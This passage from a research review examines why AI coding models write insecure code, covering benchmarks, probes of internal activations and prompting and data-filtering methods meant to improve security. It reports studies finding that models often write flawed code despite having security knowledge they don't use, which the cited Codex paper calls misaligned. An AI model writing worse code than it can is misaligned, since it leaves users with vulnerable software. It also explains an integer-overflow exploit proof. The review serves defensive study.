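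Veracode has applied this explanation inconsistently. In the spring, when models did badly on both cross-site scripting and log injection, Veracode said that both required following the data. In October, after models had improved on cross-site scripting, it attributed the gain to pattern recognition. If Veracode can reclassify a flaw after seeing the results, the explanation doesn't predict much.

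The tasks raise another difficulty, because Veracode and CWEval both ask for single functions. In the log injection failures that Cannavale and colleagues inspected, the model joined a username directly to a log message on one line. The program could have removed line breaks from the name on that same line, without following any data through other functions. Forged response headers are just as easy to prevent, but models almost always failed to prevent them.

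Whether models take a precaution may therefore depend more on how common it is than on whether it is local. Tutorials often warn about SQL injection, and frameworks have made safe web pages routine, but programmers probably seldom remove line breaks before writing to a log. Some projects also handle this in their central logging settings, in which case leaving it out of an individual function isn't careless. Testing this explanation would require counting these precautions in the training data, as with the memory checks in C.

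Some of the gains involve more than copying a single familiar line of code. To prevent path traversal, a program typically works out a file's full path and checks that it is inside the permitted folder. GPT-5.2 often included this check, although it still had trouble with paths that an attacker had disguised by encoding them.

Haynes gives a more striking example from the League, in Vyper, a compiler for a specialised programming language. When a program copied an array onto itself, the old compiler recorded the new length before copying the contents, so a later safety check used the wrong length and allowed memory access that it should have blocked. The fix was to swap the two steps. No standard security function does this, and both versions pass the functional tests. Fable 5.1 got the order right. However, the CVE number dates from 2023, so the model may have seen the fix, and this could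 be another case of recall rather than careful reasoning.

Newer models can also introduce flaws that older ones avoided. GPT-5.2 and Claude 4.5 Sonnet wrote code that read past the end of allocated memory in tasks that their predecessors had handled safely. Cannavale and colleagues attribute this to the newer models attempting low-level optimisations, which left more room for mistakes than the simple programs older models wrote. If so, a model's code can become less secure even when the model is no less careful, because the code needs more precautions.

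The security reminder may also explain part of the difference between the two main series. Veracode's average, measured without a reminder, rose by seven points between 2025 and October 2026, while the secure share in Claude Code, measured with one, roughly tripled between February and September 2026. Newer models may have improved mainly at acting on a request for security, much as the freelancers hashed passwords when asked. But the two series also use different tasks, harnesses and security checks, any of which could produce the difference. To separate these causes, researchers would need to give old and new models the same tasks, with and without the reminder.

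## Do models know more about security than their code shows?

A model that leaves out a precaution may not know about it, or may know about it and not use it. The difference matters because a prompt or a little extra training could bring out knowledge the model already has, but is much less likely to supply knowledge it lacks. *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (Chen, Tworek and colleagues, 2021) introduced OpenAI's code model Codex and named the two cases. The paper calls a model misaligned if it is "capable" of doing what the user wants but "chooses" not to, and incompetent if it lacks the ability. The quotation marks are the paper's, since it is unclear whether such a model has intentions.

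Their more exact version is testable. A model counts as capable of a behaviour if some technique, such as a better prompt or fine-tuning on far less data than pretraining used, brings out the behaviour without adding the ability. The model is misaligned if it writes the worse version of the code when it was capable of writing the better one and of telling which one the user wanted. The last condition is needed because a teacher may want vulnerable code for an exercise like WebGoat. So a model that could parameterise a database query, but joins text into it by default, is misaligned if it can also tell that an ordinary user would want the safe query.

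Chen and colleagues expected this kind of failure from imitation training. They predicted that Codex would continue insecure code with more insecure code even if it could do better, and that it would add some flaws after good prompts. They found that it wrote more bugs after buggy code than after good code.

### How a solver proves a flaw

*Broken by Default*, the study that found models failing to guard against overflow in C, also tested whether models can identify flaws in their own code. Dominik Blain and Maxime Noiseux gave seven models 500 requests each for code where security matters. Their analysis tool flagged 55.8% of the 3,500 programs as vulnerable. Rates by model ranged from 48.4% for Gemini 2.5 Flash to 62.4% for GPT-4o. The rate was 87% for integer arithmetic and 25% for cryptography, so the average depends heavily on the choice of tasks. The study left out the strongest models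 of the time.

The tool searches for risky patterns and passes some of them to Z3, a program that works out whether a set of mathematical conditions can all be true. The main example is a line of C that reserves memory for *n* whole numbers:

```
int* buf = malloc(n * sizeof(int));
```

Each number takes four bytes, so the program needs 4*n* bytes. In 32-bit arithmetic, results wrap round to zero at 2³², like a mileage counter that has run out of digits. The proof works like this:

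1. Treat *n* as an unknown that could be any 32-bit number.
2. Ask Z3 for a value of *n* that makes the wrapped result of 4 × *n* smaller than *n*.
3. One such value is 2³⁰ + 1, or 1,073,741,825. Four times this is 2³² + 4, which wraps round to 4.
4. With that value, the program reserves four bytes, enough for a single number. If it then stores all *n* numbers, it overwrites whatever comes next in memory.

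The safe version checks that *n* is small enough before multiplying.

The proof holds only if nothing earlier in the program limits *n* and the multiplication uses 32 bits. On a 64-bit computer, C normally does this multiplication in 64 bits, where that value of *n* causes no overflow. Blain and Noiseux attacked seven flaws they had selected, and six attacks worked: four caused memory errors, one cracked a password hash and one was an SQL injection. But Z3 proved only 1,055 findings, while the tool flagged about 1,950 programs, so many of the tool's judgements rest on pattern matching alone.

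In a smaller set of programs, six other analysis tools together flagged only 2 of the 90 with proven flaws. Blain and Noiseux see this as a weakness of those tools. It could also mean that some of the proven flaws are hard to trigger in practice.

### Can models recognise their own flaws?

Blain and Noiseux ran the self-review test on that smaller set, which came from five models and 50 requests. They returned 89 programs with proven flaws to the models that had written them and asked for a security review. The models identified 70 of the programs (79%) as vulnerable. Mistral Large identified all 17 of its own, and GPT-4o identified 12 of its 18. Blain and Noiseux conclude that the models have the knowledge but fail to apply it when they write code.

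There are two reasons to doubt this conclusion. First, asking for a security review hints that something may be wrong, although a hint alone doesn't seem to help much: adding a security reminder to the original requests lowered the share of flagged programs by only four percentage points. Second, it is easier to recognise a flaw than to avoid one, because a model reviewing code has the risky line in front of it, while a model writing code has to think of the danger as it solves the rest of the problem.

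The two headline percentages also can't be combined, because they come from different tasks and partly different models. The tool flagged 64.8% of programs in the smaller set, compared with 55.8% in the larger one. Blain and Noiseux founded Cobalt AI, the company that makes the analysis tool, so they have an interest in showing that models write flaws that ordinary tools miss.

The biggest problem is that the models reviewed only flawed programs. A model that called every program vulnerable would have scored 89 out of 89, so we can't tell how much of the 79% comes from recognizing actual flaws. Finding out would require testing the models on programs without flaws as well.

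Yu, Mangal and colleagues (2025), in *A Mixture of Linear Corrections Generates Secure Code*, did include sound programs. They described a type of flaw, gave examples, and asked models whether a program contained it. Half the programs were vulnerable and half were secure. Some of the results were:

| Model | Correct on vulnerable code | Correct on secure code |
|---|---|---|
| Claude | 63% | 43% |
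| Code Llama 7B | 64% | 10% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder 32B | 30% | 81% |

Claude flagged most of the vulnerable programs, but it also called more than half of the secure ones vulnerable, so it did little better than guessing. Testing it only on vulnerable programs would have overstated its ability to recognise flaws.

*Activation Probes Surface Code-Security Signals that the Model's Output Misses* (Wiryadi, 2026) tested five open models on pairs of real Python functions, one vulnerable and one repaired. The models gave both versions the same written verdict in 72% to 97% of cases. These models had at most 33 billion parameters, and stronger ones may well do better. Even so, the results make it hard to treat 70 out of 89 as a measure of knowledge.

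*SPLASH* addresses part of this problem by comparing two kinds of review. It measures how unlikely a model is to reproduce each fragment of a finished program when told to review security, and again when told to review style. Subtracting one measurement from the other removes some of the general fault-finding that any review request encourages.

### Testing knowledge and code separately

Patir, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *SoK*, tested models' security knowledge without asking them to judge code. They turned 456 rules from OWASP and from CERT's secure coding standards for C and C++ into 6,382 questions with fixed answers. The questions covered what a rule says, why breaking it is dangerous, how to follow it and when it applies. Four models' average scores ranged from 86% to 97%, depending on the model and the set of rules.

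The researchers then gave models two programming benchmarks, CWEval and BaxBench. BaxBench has 392 tasks that each require a whole web application. The table shows two of the models, and the second also appears with Codex, here OpenAI's coding agent rather than the 2021 model:

| Model and benchmark | Working | Working and secure | Secure share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-14B, CWEval | 68.9% | 41.2% | 59.8% |
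| GPT-5.1-Codex-Mini, CWEval | 84.9% | 60.5% | 71.3% |
| The same model in Codex, CWEval | 96.6% | 91.6% | 94.8% |
| Qwen2.5-14B, BaxBench | 12.8% | 3.8% | 30.0% |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Mini, BaxBench | 52.6% | 34.2% | 65.0% |
| The same model in Codex, BaxBench | 58.2% | 41.8% | 71.9% |

Patir and colleagues subtract the secure pass rate from the quiz score and call the difference the knowledge–actuation gap. Across all the models and methods they tested, the gap averages 47.9 points on CWEval and 72.9 on BaxBench. These numbers are too high as a measure of unused security knowledge, because a program that doesn't work also lowers the secure pass rate. Qwen got only 13% of the web applications working, so most of its failures on BaxBench had little to do with security. The two scores are also on different scales, since guessing earns some points on a quiz.

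The results with Codex are more convincing. The researchers didn't show the agent any results from the security tests, but the model's secure share on CWEval still rose from 71% to 95%. The model apparently could write most of the secure versions all along, which is what Chen and colleagues meant by capable. (The agent's built-in instructions may also have encouraged more care.)

Security knowledge still seems to matter. Across ten models, those that scored higher on the quiz tended to write working, secure code more often, although more capable models probably do better on both tests anyway.

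Some failures fall between missing knowledge and unused knowledge. In one task, the danger was again a line break in a web response header. One model checked the user's text, but only that it was valid UTF-8, the standard way of encoding characters. Line breaks are valid UTF-8, so the attack still worked. The model followed the general rule to check input but didn't apply the specific fact that line breaks are dangerous in headers. In another task, the same model put a user's text into a web page with no protection, which looks more like unused knowledge.

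Models may also understand some rules less well than others. All four models scored lowest on questions about why breaking a C or C++ rule is dangerous. Those scores were still fairly high, but a lack of understanding could explain part of the trouble with memory allocation.

### Finding flaws and avoiding them

The strongest models of 2026 can find flaws in real software, so ignorance is a less plausible explanation for the flaws in the code they write. Schneier (2026) reports in *OpenAI's GPT-5.5 is as Good as Mythos at Finding Security Vulnerabilities* that the UK's AI Security Institute found GPT-5.5 comparable to Anthropic's Claude Mythos at this task. But GPT-5.5 scored only 68% on Veracode's test in July 2026.

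Its successor makes the contrast clearer. OpenAI called GPT-5.6 Sol its "strongest cybersecurity model yet". Veracode's *GPT-5.6 Sol Shows Why a Better Model Isn’t a Uniformly Safer Model* compares its results from August 2026 with OpenAI's own figures:

| Test | GPT-5.5 | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|
| SEC-Bench Pro (security tasks) | 45.8% | 71.2% |
| ExploitBench (exploiting flaws) | 47.9% | 73.5% |
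| Capture-the-flag hacking challenges | 88.1% | 96.7% |
| Veracode (writing secure code) | 68% | 70% |

Sol's overall score rose by only two points, but its Python score rose from 70% to 85%, while its JavaScript score stayed the same. If Veracode still used 80 tasks, 20 for each language, Sol passed three more tasks in Python but only one or two more overall, so it must have done slightly worse in Java and C# combined. Veracode suggests that Sol may have learned safer defaults in Python without getting much better at reasoning about security.

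These tests differ in ways that could produce a contrast even if the model used everything it knew. In the cybersecurity tests, the model is told to find an attack or a flaw, and it can often try several ideas and check whether one works. Veracode's prompts don't mention security, and the model has to avoid the flaw on its first attempt. A gain of 25 points on one test and two on another also doesn't mean that one ability grew twelve times as much. But Veracode's tasks involve elementary flaws such as log injection, and a model that can exploit much subtler flaws has probably learned about them. The contrast is therefore good evidence that the model has security knowledge it doesn't use, though it doesn't show how much.

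### What a model's internal activity reveals

Researchers can also look for knowledge that doesn't appear in a model's answers. A model computes thousands of internal numbers, called activations, for every fragment of text. A probe is a simple classifier trained on these activations, like the one Karvonen used to estimate chess skill.

Yu and colleagues trained probes on the activations of three versions of Qwen2.5-Coder, and the probes correctly classified 69% to 82% of programs as vulnerable or secure. When asked directly, the same models were right 40% to 51% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. The activations evidently contained information that the models' answers didn't.

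That information may be mostly comparative. In *When Models Know but Can't Linearly Say*, Melo, Catarino and colleagues (2026) studied eight open models on C programs before and after a security fix. They found a direction for vulnerability the same way Karvonen found one for skill. In 87% to 88% of new pairs, the vulnerable version lay further along that direction than the repaired one. Judging a single program was much harder. A probe ranked a randomly chosen vulnerable program above a randomly chosen secure one only about 65% of the time.

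The lower figure is probably more relevant, because a model writing new code has no repaired version to compare it with. The higher figure may also partly reflect changes that come with any revision of code, and Melo and colleagues couldn't rule that out because they had no suitable set of ordinary revisions. When Wiryadi tested probes on types of flaw they had not been trained on, the probes ranked the vulnerable function above its repair in only 61% to 67% of cases.

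All these probes used activations from finished code. Sternfeld, Dolamic and Kucharavy (2026) looked at what happens before a model starts writing. In *Minimal Prompt Perturbations Lead to Code Vulnerabilities*, they made tiny random changes to CWEval prompts and recorded three models' activations at the end of each prompt. In one case, DeepSeek-Coder 33B was clearly able to write a check against path traversal, because it did so for the original prompt, but it left the check out when a comma in the prompt became the letter V.

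The researchers' probes predicted whether the program a model was about to write would both work and be secure. They ranked a prompt that led to success above one that led to failure about 70% of the time. They did better when security required an extra check (75%) than when it depended on one safe setting (67%). Sternfeld and colleagues suggest that a model settles the overall shape of a program early but leaves details such as the choice of algorithm until it reaches them in the code. *SecReason* (2026) also reports early drafting in models that reason before answering, and finds that 13% to 36% of the working programs they write for CWEval fail the security tests.

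But these predictions aren't necessarily evidence of security knowledge. The probes did about equally well at predicting whether a program would work, so some of what they detected may have been ordinary programming difficulty. Activations could also reveal that a model is about to omit a check even if they contain no sign that the omission is dangerous.

Wendlinger, Kowatsch and colleagues (2026), in *Security-by-Design for LLM-Based Code Generation*, make the stronger claim that models are often aware of flaws as they write them. They gave pairs of secure and insecure programs to six models, and used the difference in activations to find a direction in activation space that represents security. In their main example, the activations for a secure password function pointed along this direction, and those for a version using MD5 pointed the other way. The example is suggestive, but they don't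 count how often the activations point away from security when models write flawed code.

Adding the direction to a model's activations as it wrote code also raised the share of secure code in all six models, but not by much. The gain was about five points for DeepSeek-Coder (60.0% to 65.0%) and less than half a point for Llama 3.1. Subtracting the direction lowered the secure share in five models and slightly raised it in Llama 2. So the activations seem to contain something that influences security, but strengthening it leaves most of the flaws in place.

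Sternfeld and colleagues propose two further experiments. One is to train probes on activations recorded while the model is partway through writing code, when its choice of a weak algorithm should become easier to predict. The other is to compare the same model before and after post-training, which could help show which flaws came from pretraining and which post-training added or removed.

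## Can a prompt or the surrounding code call up expert practice?

Models sometimes leave out precautions they know about, so a different prompt might be enough to make them include those precautions. The simplest change is to ask for secure code, but its effect has varied widely between experiments. *Benchmarking Prompt Engineering Techniques for Secure Code Generation with GPT Models* (Bruni, Gabrielli and colleagues, 2025) cites a test in which Firouzi and Ghafari asked GPT-3.5 to answer 100 Stack Overflow questions about encryption. Only three answers were free of security mistakes, but 42 were when the researchers asked for a "secure" solution. In *Broken by Default*, however, a security reminder lowered the share of flagged programs only from 64.8% to 60.8%.

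### Reminders and named flaws

In *BaxBench*, Vero, Mündler and colleagues (2025) compared general security reminders with more specific ones. They asked models to write 28 small web applications, such as a forum and a calculator, in each of 14 web frameworks, 392 tasks in all. They then tested whether each program worked and attacked it with exploits written by security experts. When the prompt didn't mention security, the best of 11 models, OpenAI's o3-mini, wrote working and secure programs for 35% of the tasks. The exploits broke about half of each model's working programs.

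The researchers then gave the strongest models two other prompts. One added a general reminder to follow security best practices, and the other named every flaw that the exploits would target and told the model how to avoid it. The general reminder considerably helped the three reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before they answer, but made no significant difference to the others. Naming the flaws gave every model its highest secure pass rate, but generally reduced the number of programs that worked. (Vero and colleagues call this prompt unrealistic, because developers can seldom list every danger in advance.)

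Secure code may break more often because there is more of it. On average, working programs that resisted the exploits were 5.9% longer than those that didn't. For calculator programs, the difference was 15.1%. The shortest way to build a calculator is to run whatever the user types as code, which lets an attacker run any code. A secure calculator has to check the input first.

Naming the flaw helped much less in SusVibes, where agents add a feature to an existing project. Zhao and colleagues had already included a general reminder in their main experiments. With Claude 4 Sonnet in SWE-agent, they also tried naming the type of flaw that the original programmer had introduced. In another version, they gave the agent a list of all the flaw types in the benchmark and asked it to pick the relevant ones before writing any code. Their percentages correspond to these counts:

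| Prompt | Working | Working and secure | Secure share |
|---|---|---|---|
| General reminder | 106 of 186 | 22 of 186 | 21% |
| Agent picks the likely flaws first | 93 of 186 | 27 of 186 | 29% |
| Researchers name the flaw | 103 of 186 | 28 of 186 | 27% |

When the agent picked the types of flaw first, the share of working solutions fell by seven percentage points and only five more solutions were secure. The agent picked about seven types per task, though usually only one was relevant, and it still often missed that one. Even when the researchers named the flaw, 75 of the 103 working solutions failed the security tests. The name of a flaw can be a vague hint. For example, a warning about timing differences doesn't tell an agent that a password check should run a dummy calculation for accounts without a usable password.

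*Broken by Default* also used a fairly specific reminder, which told five models to guard against integer overflow and follow best practice. Each model answered 50 requests, and the number of flagged programs fell from 162 to 152 out of 250. Mistral Large wrote six fewer flagged programs and Llama 3.3 wrote one more. Flaws in memory allocation hardly changed, although the overflow instruction should have prevented them. Blain and Noiseux conclude that a reminder doesn't override habits learned from public C code. But the tool's 32-bit assumption may make the models look less responsive than they were.

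### Checklists

A developer who can't predict the flaws in a particular task can still give the model a standard list of precautions. *The Effect of Security-Focused Prompts on Reported Findings* (Andročec, 2026) tested this on complete web applications. Claude Code (running Claude Opus 4.8) and Codex (running GPT-5.5) each built 100 applications twice. The second time, the prompt ended with a paragraph of security requirements, including parameterised queries, password hashing with bcrypt or Argon2, and secure settings for session cookies.

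With this paragraph, scanners reported about a third fewer problems per application, with a similar effect for both agents. Serious problems in the code the agents wrote themselves fell by nearly half. Andročec didn't confirm any of the findings with an attack and checked only that the applications would start, so we don't know how many became harder to break into or stopped doing what the user wanted.

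The checklist also made the applications bigger. They declared roughly twice as many outside software packages, some of which had known vulnerabilities, so the total number of serious findings rose, although the number of warnings per package didn't. Because every application got the same checklist, even one that only greeted a visitor by name, the agents often added logins and user sessions to applications that had no user accounts. A specialist would have chosen the precautions each application needed.

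Models can also write the checklist themselves. Soltanian Fard Jahromi, Tahir and colleagues (2026), in *On Fixing Insecure AI-Generated Code through Model Fine-Tuning and Prompting Strategies*, gave five models ten unfinished programs in each of four languages. They scored the resulting code by adding up the severity of the flaws that a scanner found. A checklist written by the researchers reduced this score by 44% on average. When they instead asked each model to write a prompt for secure coding, and then used that prompt, the score fell by 60%. The models evidently knew a good deal about secure coding that they didn't use by default. (The researchers' list wasn't very well suited to the tasks. It included buffer overflows, which are rarely a concern in Python, Java, JavaScript or Go.)

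Some of these gains came with code that worked less often. In Go, a DeepSeek model passed 67% of functional tests with the ordinary prompt and 48% with the prompt it had written itself. But for many other combinations of model and language the drop was small, and GPT-4.1 did slightly better in Java with the researchers' checklist than without it.

### Finding the risks in each task first

BRACE is a method that tries to combine the convenience of a general reminder with the precision of naming the flaw. It comes from Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Activating Latent Security Knowledge through LLM-Guided Risk Analysis for Secure Code Generation*, and works in three steps:

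1. **List the risks.** A language model reads the request and lists types of flaw that could plausibly arise. It sees neither the finished code nor the benchmark's own label for the task.
2. **Look them up.** An ordinary program checks each type against the CWE catalogue, removes any that don't exist, and adds the catalogue's description and advice.
3. **Write the code.** The model under test receives the original request followed by this advice.

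The main benchmark, CyberNative, has 142 test tasks in each of C++, Java and Python. The table shows the average share of programs judged safe. The open models were two versions each of Qwen3 and Gemma 3, ranging from 4 to 14 billion parameters. The commercial models included Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol.

| What the model received | Four small open models | Six commercial models |
|---|---|---|
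| The request alone | 17.8% | 21.8% |
| A general reminder | 33.9% | 84.3% |
| Advice on randomly chosen flaws | 44.2% | not tested |
| Names of the likely flaws | 88.0% | not tested |
| Names, descriptions and advice (BRACE) | 91.2% | 95.4% |

The small models did nearly as well with only the names of the likely flaws as with the full advice, so they seem to have been able to avoid most of these flaws without being told how. But the share of safe code peaked when the prompt covered three to five types of flaw, and with 100 types it fell below 40% in C++.

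These percentages are hard to apply elsewhere because some of the benchmark's requests, unusually, ask for unsafe code. One request is to put a long piece of text into a C++ array that is too small for it, then use `strcpy` to copy the text into an even smaller array. A model has to depart from these instructions to write a safe program, so the low scores in the first row partly show that models do what users ask. With BRACE, one model used a safer function but also shortened the text the user had specified.

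Nobody tested whether the CyberNative programs worked, and a small language model trained on the benchmark's own examples classified them as safe or unsafe. The model agreed with human judgements on 84% of 142 generated Python programs. Random errors on that scale couldn't produce a rise from 34% to 91%, but the model might also classify programs as safe merely because they look cautious.

Benchmarks that run the code show smaller gains. On CWEval, Xu and colleagues gave six open models ten attempts per task and counted a task as solved if at least one program was both working and secure. The average was 49.7% with no mention of security, 61.9% with a general reminder and 69.6% with BRACE. They also ran the Python, JavaScript and Go tasks from BaxBench with Gemma 4 31B, and their percentages match these counts:

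| Prompt | Working | Working and secure | Secure share |
|---|---|---|---|
| No reminder | 203 of 308 | 104 of 308 | 51% |
| General reminder | 199 of 308 | 115 of 308 | 58% |
| BRACE | 191 of 308 | 130 of 308 | 68% |

Gemma 4 31B wrote 26 more secure programs with BRACE than with the plain prompt, but 12 fewer working ones. Most of the gain in secure programs was in Go, while in JavaScript the number rose only from 39 to 40. Gemma also listed the risks in BRACE, so it apparently improved by following its own analysis, with help from the catalogue.

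### Asking the model to revise its code

Another approach is to have the model write a program and then look for flaws. Datta, Aljohani and Do (2025), in *Secure Code Generation at Scale with Reflexion*, had five open models answer 1,404 requests and revise each program three times. The average share of secure programs rose from 70.7% to 79.4%, with about two thirds of that gain in the first round. Some later revisions introduced new flaws. The models had help from a scanner, which reported the types of flaw it found in each draft. The same scanner measured the results, so the models could have improved their scores by removing the patterns it recognised.

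Bruni and colleagues asked OpenAI models to criticise a program's security and then improve the program based on the criticism, without giving them any scanner results. This repaired 42% to 69% of the flaws, depending on the model.

Xu and colleagues also tested revision with their four small models. Each model wrote a draft, reviewed it for weaknesses, and then repaired it in a fresh conversation. The share of safe programs rose from 17.8% to 54.9%, which is higher than with a general reminder but far below BRACE's 91.2%. A repair can fix only what the review found, and small models may miss many flaws even when reviewing finished code.

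### Telling the model that it is an expert

If a model writes like the author that the prompt suggests, describing that author as an expert should improve the code. Bruni and colleagues tried several such prompts on 202 Python tasks that were likely to produce flaws, with ten answers per task. One prompt began "Act as a software security expert", and another described the model as a developer who is very aware of security and avoids weaknesses. The most effective opening line they tried reduced flaws by up to 56% in GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini.

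This doesn't tell us whether the suggested identity had any effect, because both descriptions mention security and so also work as reminders to consider it. Researchers could separate the two effects by describing an author who is skilled in general, without mentioning security. *Prompt Structure Redistributes, Not Reduces* (2026) did describe the model as a senior software engineer, but it seems to have done so in every version of its prompt, so it can't show what difference the description made.

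In an early experiment, Pearce and colleagues took one of their Copilot tasks, which involved an SQL query, and varied details such as the author's name and the comments. Bruni and colleagues report that such small changes could affect whether the code was safe, but Pearce and colleagues thought that secure or insecure SQL elsewhere in the project had the strongest influence. The experiment used a single task and a model from 2021, so it is only weak evidence about current models.

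Describing the user instead of the code's author seems to make little difference. *When Who You Are Can Change the Code You Get* (2026) added demographic details about the user to programming requests and found no systematic pattern in the security of the code from either of two models. For GPT-OSS-120B, a scanner reported between 34 and 71 problems depending on the description, compared with 48 when the prompt gave no demographic details. But demographics reveal little about how carefully somebody programs, so this is a weak test of whether models imitate a suggested author.

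### Careless code and irrelevant words

Code in the prompt should be better evidence about an author than a job title, because it shows how the author writes code. The early Codex experiments fit this idea, since Codex wrote more bugs after buggy code than after good code.

In a newer test that partly addresses the same question, Soltanian Fard Jahromi and colleagues showed models an insecure program and told them not to write code like it. This reduced the study's severity score by only about 20% on average, the smallest improvement of any prompt they tried. In JavaScript, the number of programs with at least one flaw even rose slightly. The researchers suggest that the insecure example may have reinforced the pattern it was meant to discourage.

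That is plausible, but the models may also have lacked information. In the prompt the paper reproduces, the researchers called the example insecure without explaining why, while their checklist named specific precautions. We also can't tell how much the careless example itself influenced the models, because the researchers didn't show them the same code without the warning, or a secure program in its place.

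Irrelevant words can affect security too. In 2025, the security company CrowdStrike reported that political terms unrelated to the task changed how secure DeepSeek's code was. *The Language of Security* (2026) removed one phrase at a time from requests to open models and concluded that phrasing affects the security of the code. In experiments by Sternfeld and colleagues, a stray letter V made one model leave out a check.

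A political term might make a model infer a different author, but a misplaced letter V hardly suggests a worse programmer. It seems more likely that, for some precautions, the secure and insecure versions are about equally probable, so almost any change can affect which one the model writes.

### Why the results disagree

Results differ partly because some prompts leave more of the analysis to the model than others. To benefit from a general reminder, a model must identify the relevant dangers and then avoid them. Small models seem to have more trouble with the first step. When Xu and colleagues asked their four small models to predict the flaw in each CWEval task, the right type was among their top three guesses only 9% to 33% of the time, compared with 58% for Gemma 4 31B. But the same small models usually wrote safe CyberNative programs when given the names of the likely flaws.

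When given a general reminder about security, stronger models apparently do more of this analysis without being told to. The reminder raised the share of safe code by about 16 percentage points for the small models and by more than 60 for the commercial ones. Vero and colleagues concluded that strong reasoning is crucial for benefiting from such a reminder, but Xu and colleagues got the commercial models' large gain with optional reasoning switched off. Writing out the reasoning may therefore matter less for current models, at least when the danger is as obvious as it often is in CyberNative.

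The kind of fix also matters. In CyberNative, a model can often make a program safe by choosing a different function on one line. In SusVibes, the fix may depend on code elsewhere in a large project. Soltanian Fard Jahromi and colleagues likewise found that prompts nearly always removed SQL injection, which has a standard local fix, but were much less effective against poor input validation and missing limits on repeated requests.

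Datta and colleagues found a similar difference before any revision. Models typically avoided cross-site scripting and passwords written into the code in 85% to 90% of programs, which the researchers attribute to the fixes being local and standardised. For path traversal and unsalted hashes, the rates were only 10% to 35%. But in Veracode's tests, models avoided cross-site scripting less than 20% of the time on average. The type of flaw is therefore a poor guide to how hard it is to avoid, because the task, the framework and the scanner also matter.

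Some studies also disagree because they measure different things. Andročec cites work by Kharma and colleagues, who found that prompts changed which types of flaw appeared without significantly reducing the total. *Prompt Structure Redistributes, Not Reduces* reached a similar conclusion using tasks from the collection that Xu and colleagues used. Results from Soltanian Fard Jahromi and colleagues suggest how this can happen. In Java, their checklist reduced the severity score by 31% but the number of flawed programs by only 10%, so a study that counts flawed programs could miss most of the improvement. Models sometimes replaced a serious flaw with a milder one, or introduced a new weakness in code they added to check the input.

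### Do prompts work by suggesting a careful author?

The best evidence for the hidden-author view is that surrounding code affects what a model writes. Codex's response to buggy code and the apparent influence of nearby SQL on Copilot both fit this view well. But both models are old, and a model could also copy a nearby pattern without inferring anything about who wrote it.

Reminders are harder to interpret because a model would write more secure code after one whether it imitated the people in the password experiments or had learned during post-training to follow instructions. The six commercial models improved even more than the people did, which is consistent with a contribution from post-training, although the tasks were different.

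BRACE gives some evidence that the hidden-author view doesn't explain its gains. Advice on randomly chosen flaws comes from the same catalogue and looks just as much like a security specialist's work. If prompts worked mainly by suggesting such an author, the random advice should have helped almost as much as the relevant advice. But only 44.2% of programs were safe with random advice, compared with 91.2% with BRACE, so most of the improvement seems to have come from pointing out the relevant flaw.

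## Can filtering or labelling the training data raise the level of care?

A prompt affects one request at a time, and most users won't write a good one. If models imitate their training data, developers could instead raise the default level of care by changing the data. They could remove careless code before training, or label it as careless and then ask the trained model for careful code.

In the earlier example, 30 of every 100 programmers parameterise a database query and the other 70 join text. If a scanner recognised 80% of the joined queries (also an invented figure) and never flagged a parameterised one, removing the flagged code would leave 30 safe queries and 14 unsafe ones. A perfect imitator at temperature 1 would then write the safe query 68% of the time instead of 30%. Near temperature 0, it would go from never writing the safe query to always writing it.

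Labels would give the same percentages, because 44 queries would be labelled good and 30 of those would be safe. But the model would also train on the 56 queries labelled bad, so it could still learn what a joined query looks like.

Filtering and labelling both depend heavily on how well the scanner detects flaws. If it caught only about a tenth of the flawed code, as CodeQL did in the hand check by Dai and colleagues, filtering would raise the share of safe queries from 30% to only about 32%.

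### Choosing popular or instructive code

Some early projects selected code by popularity, measured by the stars that GitHub users give to projects they like. Ben Allal, Li and colleagues (2023) tested this in *SantaCoder* on models with 1.1 billion parameters. Keeping only files from projects with at least five stars removed more than 60% of the data, and the resulting model was worse at programming than one trained without the filter. The share of tasks it could solve at least once in 100 attempts was 3 to 6 percentage points lower. It exactly restored a hidden line in a working Java program 54% of the time, compared with 64% without the filter.

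The smaller dataset may partly explain this, but the two models began to differ early in training, so Ben Allal and colleagues think the selected code was also less suitable. *OpenCoder* (2024) repeated the test with 1.5-billion-parameter models and attributed the poor result to a loss of variety.

Neither experiment measured security, so the filter could have made the models more careful but less capable. But stars are a doubtful sign of care. According to *Six Million (Suspected) Fake Stars in GitHub* (2024), start-ups buy fake stars to impress investors, and criminals use them to promote malware. Even genuine stars mostly show that people find a project useful or interesting. *Seed-Coder* (2025) still required at least 100 stars when selecting projects for its collection of 74 million code changes, but it also required 100 days of maintenance activity, which may be a better sign of care.

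In *Textbooks Are All You Need*, Gunasekar, Zhang and colleagues (2023) selected code useful for teaching. GPT-4 rated about 100,000 samples of Python code by their value to a student learning the basics. The researchers trained a simpler classifier to predict these ratings and used it to choose about 6 billion tokens from a collection of more than 35 billion.

"Textbooks Are All You Need" measured the effect of filtering with HumanEval, a set of 164 short Python problems. A model with 350 million parameters solved 12.2% of them after training on the unfiltered collection and 17.7% after training on the selected part, with fewer than half as many training steps. Adding synthetic textbooks written by GPT-3.5 raised the score to 20.1%.

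This shows that selecting training data can make a model better at programming, but neither the filter nor the test covered security. The paper's example of highly rated code is short functions that calculate distances between vectors, which hardly need security precautions. A filter that selects such code may leave fewer examples of logins and database queries, whether careful or careless.

*Towards Scalable Data Diversification for Language Model Pretraining via Leverage Score Sampling* (2026) found that several filters designed for general web text missed many code-related documents, even though the filters' training examples included code.

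### Removing code that a scanner flags

Improta, Tufano and colleagues (2025), in *Quality In, Quality Out*, tested filtering more directly. They collected 4.4 million Python functions paired with descriptions and checked the functions with 686 Semgrep rules, 582 of which concern security. Semgrep flagged 5.0% of the functions for at least one problem and found syntax errors in another 0.8%.

The researchers then fine-tuned two copies of DeepSeek-Coder 1.3B, one on all the functions and the other on only the clean ones. Each copy wrote the same 551,641 new functions. Semgrep flagged 5.85% of the functions from the first copy and 2.16% of those from the second. Programming ability hardly changed. The first copy solved 51% of the HumanEval problems and the second solved 50%.

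The improvement was smaller for security than for code quality in general. The paper gives the total number of findings and the percentage of each type, which correspond to these approximate counts:

| Type of finding | Trained on all functions | Trained on clean functions | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maintainability | 47,900 | 13,800 | 71% |
| Best practice | 18,400 | 4,600 | 75% |
| Security | 5,000 | 2,800 | 45% |
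| Correctness | 1,900 | 1,300 | 32% |
| All types | 73,300 | 22,500 | 69% |

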